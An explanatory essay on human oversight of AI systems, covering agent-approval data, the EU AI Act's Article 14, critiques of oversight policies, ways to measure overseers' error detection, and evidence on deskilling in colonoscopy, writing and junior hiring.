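People who use agents a lot seem to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks for approval of each action but lets users switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

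More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people move from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures could have others. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked working with the agent, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

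Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The study didn't measure how many mistakes users let through, so it can't establish whether experienced users supervise better or worse.

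The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These questions don't help when the agent is confident but wrong.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly labelled them as involving a person, so the true shares are probably lower.

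Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. If that is right, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would have to review 8 in every 1,000. But it would first have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a command that seems to tidy a folder may delete the only copy of a file.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The research on approval fatigue supports that view, but Anthropic sells the agent, and its own data don't compare safety with and without such approvals. Its best evidence on outcomes comes from its own staff. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though better models may explain both changes.

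### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

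The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Its fourth paragraph requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor how it works, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also remain aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

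Most of this list concerns causal power and epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias comes closest to self-control, but people can know about a bias and still not resist it. Research that Green cites found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The Act separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

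*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties because providers must enable awareness of the bias but don't control the context of use, which is part of its cause. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how much time the overseer has for each case. The paper also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the warning exists, but would struggle to prove that an overseer had forgotten it at a particular time.

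The fifth paragraph, reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, is stricter. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately verify it. If each person wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent. The figure rises to 10 per cent if the second person simply follows the first, so it matters that they verify the match separately. The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, border, migration and asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

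None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

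### Rules that protect flawed systems

A legal duty to provide oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions that machines make alone, some require that officials remain free to depart from a machine's advice, and others call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green finds that people largely cannot provide such oversight, and argues that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public and officials that a flawed algorithm is safe to adopt.

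One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because if the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it may, the court's worries about its quality still apply.

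Oversight policies can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The vendors blamed the system's users, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, so investigators would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green argues that the chief and the vendors, who chose to use such a system, bore more of the responsibility. The investigators were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

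Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. He would ban some uses outright because even perfect oversight would not make them just. His evidence comes largely from risk scores and other older tools, and some of it is positive. In one evaluation he cites, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An agency could treat the written justification as a formality, so the proposal depends on reviewers being willing to reject plans.

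*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". By analogy with greenwashing, "humanwashing" is language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a person whose effect nobody has shown. In early work on remote control, there was an actual loop, in which information came from sensors and instructions went back to motors. But friends also keep each other "in the loop" by sharing news that nobody is expected to act on. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they only receive information.

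Organisations can benefit from this vagueness because some protections in EU data law cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may avoid them by adding a person who does very little. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect they have, and what evidence there is for it. They don't estimate how often the answers are unsatisfactory. Their objection to the loop metaphor is also stronger for a program that scores loan applications than for an agent, because an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, and a person can take part in that loop.

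The strongest reply concerns the people the decisions affect. Someone whose benefits have stopped may want to explain a circumstance the form had no box for, and to hold somebody responsible if the decision was wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of the need for "a place to turn to" when things go badly. This reason for involving a human would hold even if the human made no fewer mistakes than the machine.

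It is still a reason to have someone with real power, though the payments clerk would be a poor choice. An appeals officer who hears 30 disputed cases a week, with an hour for each and the authority to reverse them, could fill that role without approving any decision in advance. But Green notes that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed and may lack the knowledge or means to complain. If a system wrongly refuses 200 people and one in ten appeals, the officer never sees the other 180. Somebody also has to check a sample of the undisputed refusals, and the people who chose the system have to be accountable for any errors found.

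### Measuring oversight

An organisation can measure whether an overseer makes a difference. The easiest figure to collect is the intervention rate, the share of actions that the overseer stops or changes, but it means little alone. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are faulty. A careful overseer might reject exactly those 20. An overseer who rejected 20 actions at random would have the same intervention rate but catch fewer than one fault on average.

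The two differ in their detection rate, which is the share of faults the overseer notices. The organisation can measure this rate with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", as it can when reviewers check a sample. It also has to count how often the overseer stops good actions, because an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

To prevent harm, an overseer must notice a fault, act in time and intervene effectively. If the overseer notices 70 per cent of faults, acts in time on 80 per cent of those, and the intervention works 90 per cent of the time, oversight prevents about half of the harm (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50). Drills can test the later steps, for instance by measuring how long a real stop command takes to halt an agent that has already handed work to other agents.

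Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often an overseer catches errors. If an overseer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 46 and 88 per cent. With 70 out of 100, the range is 60 to 79 per cent. At one planted error a day, a test of that size takes 100 working days, although a team can finish sooner by pooling its results. Planting many errors at once would be quicker, but people who see errors often may stay more alert than they would in normal work, which would make the detection rate look too high. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and the software must stop any that the overseer misses from taking effect.

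To spot possible lapses in attention between tests, Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews of complex work that take no longer than reviews of simple work, and overseers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. They concede that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. An overseer could also defeat the timing measure by leaving a request open for two minutes before approving it.

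When overseers miss planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues propose that the employer give them a break, rotate them or retrain them. If the detection rate stays low, human review is giving little protection, and the organisation needs tighter limits on the agent or a different system. Green's proposal would require a government agency to produce evidence of how well overseers detect errors before it used the system.

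## Preserving human skill and independent judgement

Overseers who keep missing planted errors may be tired, but they may also have lost the skill that checking requires. In *Ironies of Automation*, the cognitive psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can cause this loss in industrial plants, where engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator. The operator spends most days watching a process that runs itself, and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, yet the operator no longer gets the daily practice that running the plant by hand provided. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator can gradually become an inexperienced one. The commentary *Ironies of automation* (2020) points out that an emergency calls for a more skilled operator than ordinary running does.

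Inner Airmanship (2018) quotes Bainbridge's description of designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave operators the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. No one plans the resulting job, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little in the control room to help operators do them.

Automation can make operators worse at taking over when the machine fails and still reduce the total number of failures. Suppose a machine fails on 100 of 10,000 cases, and an operator in regular practice rescues 90 of them, which leaves 10 failures. A better machine fails on only 10, but the operator practises a tenth as often and rescues 6, which leaves 4. The system is safer, but a manager who still counts on a 90 per cent rescue rate will expect one failure instead of four.

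The experts in the 1,000-question service, by contrast, get hard questions all day. They no longer see the ordinary ones, so they lose their sense of what a normal case looks like.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* to look for deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability through reliance on a machine.

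In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

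Other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may look less carefully, with or without AI, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

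Two other results don't fit well with a loss of skill. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most important kind, found per colonoscopy was about the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Even with the program's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

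Budzyń and colleagues suggest that unaided performance may instead have fallen, and that the program made up only part of the loss. If so, trials that compare aided with unaided examinations overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors' unaided performance has declined.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the levels in the table cannot be compared between countries. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

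| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did not benefit from the program, and they showed no clear loss after it was removed. The confidence interval for their final rate runs from about 23 to 31 per cent, so a fall of five points is still possible, and the two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest.

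Pedersen and colleagues hoped that the inexperienced doctors would learn from the program. The doctors' rate stayed above its starting level, but the improvement nearly vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also took years, and beginners usually improve over that time anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

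The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If both results are right, people may look less carefully while they are used to having AI help, and become more careful again after they stop using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when a program marked growths for them. A lapse of attention is easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either can cause a doctor to miss an adenoma.

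### Writing, calculators and older technologies

Using a language model to write may weaken skill more than using a program that marks growths, because the model can produce the whole piece of work. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine, or with neither. In the first session, 83 per cent of those who used the model (15 of 18 people, if the three groups were equal in size) could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. The study had not been peer reviewed, and a published comment has since documented problems in its analysis. Someone who can't quote an essay may still be able to write one, so the result is at most indirect evidence of deskilling.

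Surveys have found similar results but cannot establish the cause. In one survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Their trust may have led them to think less, or they may have trusted the AI with tasks that needed little thought.

Research on older tools is more reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two pooled analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. A third pooled analysis, of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people whose memory is failing may also give up using technology, which would produce the same pattern. The evidence on calculators may not carry over to language models, because a pupil with a calculator still has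 to decide what to calculate, while someone who asks a model for an essay can also hand over the decision about what to write.

### Where future experts come from

Besides deskilling people who already have a skill, machines may keep others from acquiring it, since most experts begin with routine work under supervision. A junior lawyer reads ordinary contracts and a junior programmer fixes small bugs, and both slowly learn what to expect and what looks wrong. When machines do this work, existing experts can carry on, but fewer people learn to replace them.

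Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic's workforce. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, they found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, and the junior share of technical staff from 21 to 14 per cent since early 2025. The number of junior staff may still have grown, because the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors among them doubled (3 × 14 / 21 = 2). Technical hiring grew as well, so the number of juniors hired fell only if that growth was less than threefold.

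Some managers named AI as a cause. In April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of it. The company's rapid growth may also contribute, since a fast-growing company may prefer people who need little supervision and can attract more experienced applicants as it becomes better known.

The study also found that managers increasingly assess applicants on judgement and commitment instead of the skills that AI automates, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. This disadvantages beginners, because people learn much of their judgement by doing the routine work the company now gives to machines.

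A Harvard working paper found a similar pattern across 285,000 US firms, as reported in Observer's *A.I. Is Eroding the ‘Bottom Rungs’ of Career Ladders, Harvard Researchers Warn* (2025). At the 3.7 per cent of firms that had adopted AI, junior employment fell by 7.7 per cent in the six quarters from early 2023, while senior employment kept rising. It fell mostly because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because they laid them off. However, junior employment had begun to flatten in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November, so AI may not explain the whole change. In July 2026 Fortune reported that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who worked on the workforce study, still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market overall.

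A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, of whom 40 retire each year. Training takes ten years and half of all beginners complete it, so the profession needs 80 beginners a year. If that number falls by two thirds, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, because the people already in training still finish. After that, about 13 new experts a year replace the 40 who retire, and ten years later about 730 experts are left. An employer that foresaw the shortage would still have little reason to train more people than it needed, since competitors could hire them away.

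The shortage of experts can do harm because machines have not reduced the need for them as quickly as the supply has fallen. A system that relies on people to catch a machine's rare failures still needs some who can recognise those failures.

### Judgements that grow alike

People who use the same tool can also come to make the same mistakes, and combining their judgements removes only the errors they do not share. Suppose five doctors each diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly, with independent errors. Their majority vote is then right in about 94 per cent of cases. If all five then consult the same program, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and adopt its answer in the same half of the cases, each doctor's accuracy rises to 85 per cent. But in those cases the vote only repeats the program's answer, so the majority's accuracy falls to about 92 per cent (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 94). A hospital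 that tracked only individual accuracy would miss this decline.

The Polish data contain weak evidence of convergence. Before the program arrived, unaided detection rates at the four centres ranged from 21.7 to 39.7 per cent. The published counts imply a range of 19.0 to 27.6 per cent afterwards. Female doctors had found adenomas in 37.5 per cent of patients and male doctors in 25.2 per cent, and afterwards both groups found them in 22.4 per cent. However, Budzyń and colleagues note that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway. Similar rates also do not prove that the doctors were missing the same growths. Testing that would require several doctors to examine the same recordings.

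An organisation that records people's first answers separately can use them to check whether people's judgements are becoming more alike. If two reviewers are each wrong on 20 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 per cent. If both are instead wrong on 12 per cent, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. Some of this correlation comes from hard cases that mislead everyone, so a rise over the years on cases of similar difficulty is better evidence of convergence than any single figure.

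### Practice, rotation and planted errors

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend "AI-off practice", which means periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, since good aided results can hide a decline in unaided ones. The letter does not test either proposal.

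The Polish study suggests that regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. After the AI program was introduced, the doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it (648 of 1,382), far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule. If the fall in detection was real, this practice did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors needed longer periods without AI, or someone to tell them what they had missed.

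Unaided practice on real patients also has a drawback if the machine helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a clinic that did 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies unaided would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. At Zhou's hospital, where a three-month trial of a similar program found no benefit, unaided practice would not lower detection.

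Simulation avoids the risk to patients, as it does for airline passengers when pilots practise emergencies on the ground. The aviation research that Margondai and colleagues cite suggests what such practice should cover. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact, but they became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An hour of flying by hand in good weather would exercise the skills that need it least. (In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite another study in which manual skills did decline.)

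Rotation gives people longer spells of unaided work. In a team of six, each person could spend two months a year doing the job by hand while the others supervise machines. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors performed about as well as before once they had permanently lost access to AI. This is mildly encouraging, but the trial did not test rotation. Moving people from one monitoring job to another would relieve boredom without giving them any practice.

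Planted errors can train people as well as test them. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 actions and a reviewer sees 100 actions a day, the reviewer sees a real one about once a month. One planted error a day gives about twenty times as much practice, and the software can immediately show the reviewer what they missed. General warnings seem to do less. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. However, reviewers may get better only at spotting the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. None of the studies above tests whether such practice preserves skill over several years.

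### Tools that strengthen a person's reasoning

Another approach is to change what the machine gives people. Koon (2025), in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, proposes "preconclusive" tools, which offer relevant information and ways of reasoning about it but leave the conclusion to the user. A physician with a difficult case might get the findings that usually separate two diagnoses and a question about which findings she has checked. The tool might then present the case for the diagnosis she favours least. After thinking about it, she could prompt the machine in turn by asking it to run an analysis.

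Koon argues for this partly because courses in critical thinking produce only moderate or inconsistent improvements. Students may take these courses years before they need the skills, which they then have to apply to problems unlike the examples in class. A language model can adapt a general method to a specific problem while someone is working on it. Koon hopes that people would pick up the method in the process and use it without AI.

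That hope needs testing, and Koon presents the idea as a programme of research. People who always receive counter-arguments from a machine may get less practice at thinking of their own. If everyone receives the same prompts, their reasoning could also become more alike. The three-phase design of the Norwegian trial would suit this question. Researchers would measure people's reasoning before they had the tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. A benefit that remained in the last phase would mean the people themselves had improved.

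Using such tools also takes longer than being given an answer. A physician with five minutes per patient may reasonably want just the diagnosis, and an employer who judges her by cases per hour will give her a strong incentive to ask for it.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Trying to preserve every skill would waste a lot of effort. Van de Sande and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a machine does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might take more care exposing the whole bowel wall and classifying growths. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

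Misleading automation is the most demanding of these conditions. If a calculator breaks, its owner notices and borrows another, so few adults need to do long division quickly. But someone who types an extra zero gets a wrong answer with no warning, and will catch it only if they know roughly what the answer should be. This makes estimation a skill worth keeping, even for people who no longer need long division.

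The criterion can be put as a comparison. Practising a skill is worthwhile if

n × (s₁ − s₀) × L > C

where n is the number of cases a year in which the machine is missing or wrong and the skill would matter, s₁ and s₀ are the shares of those cases that people handle correctly with and without practice, L is the loss from handling one badly, and C is the yearly cost of the practice. If a clinic has 20 such cases a year, and 40 hours of practice raise the share its staff handle correctly from 60 to 80 per cent, each additional case costs 10 hours. That is cheap for a missed cancer and absurd for a badly formatted letter.

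An organisation can reduce C by having only a few people keep a skill, provided the others can recognise when to call these experts and the experts can arrive in time. Skills that people can relearn quickly are also safer to let go, if the failure leaves enough time to relearn them.

The comparison leaves out skills that matter mainly because people learn other skills through them. An experienced lawyer may be able to stop summarising routine contracts by hand and lose that ability without harm, but a trainee who never learns it may be unable, ten years later, to tell that a machine's summary has left out the penalty clause.
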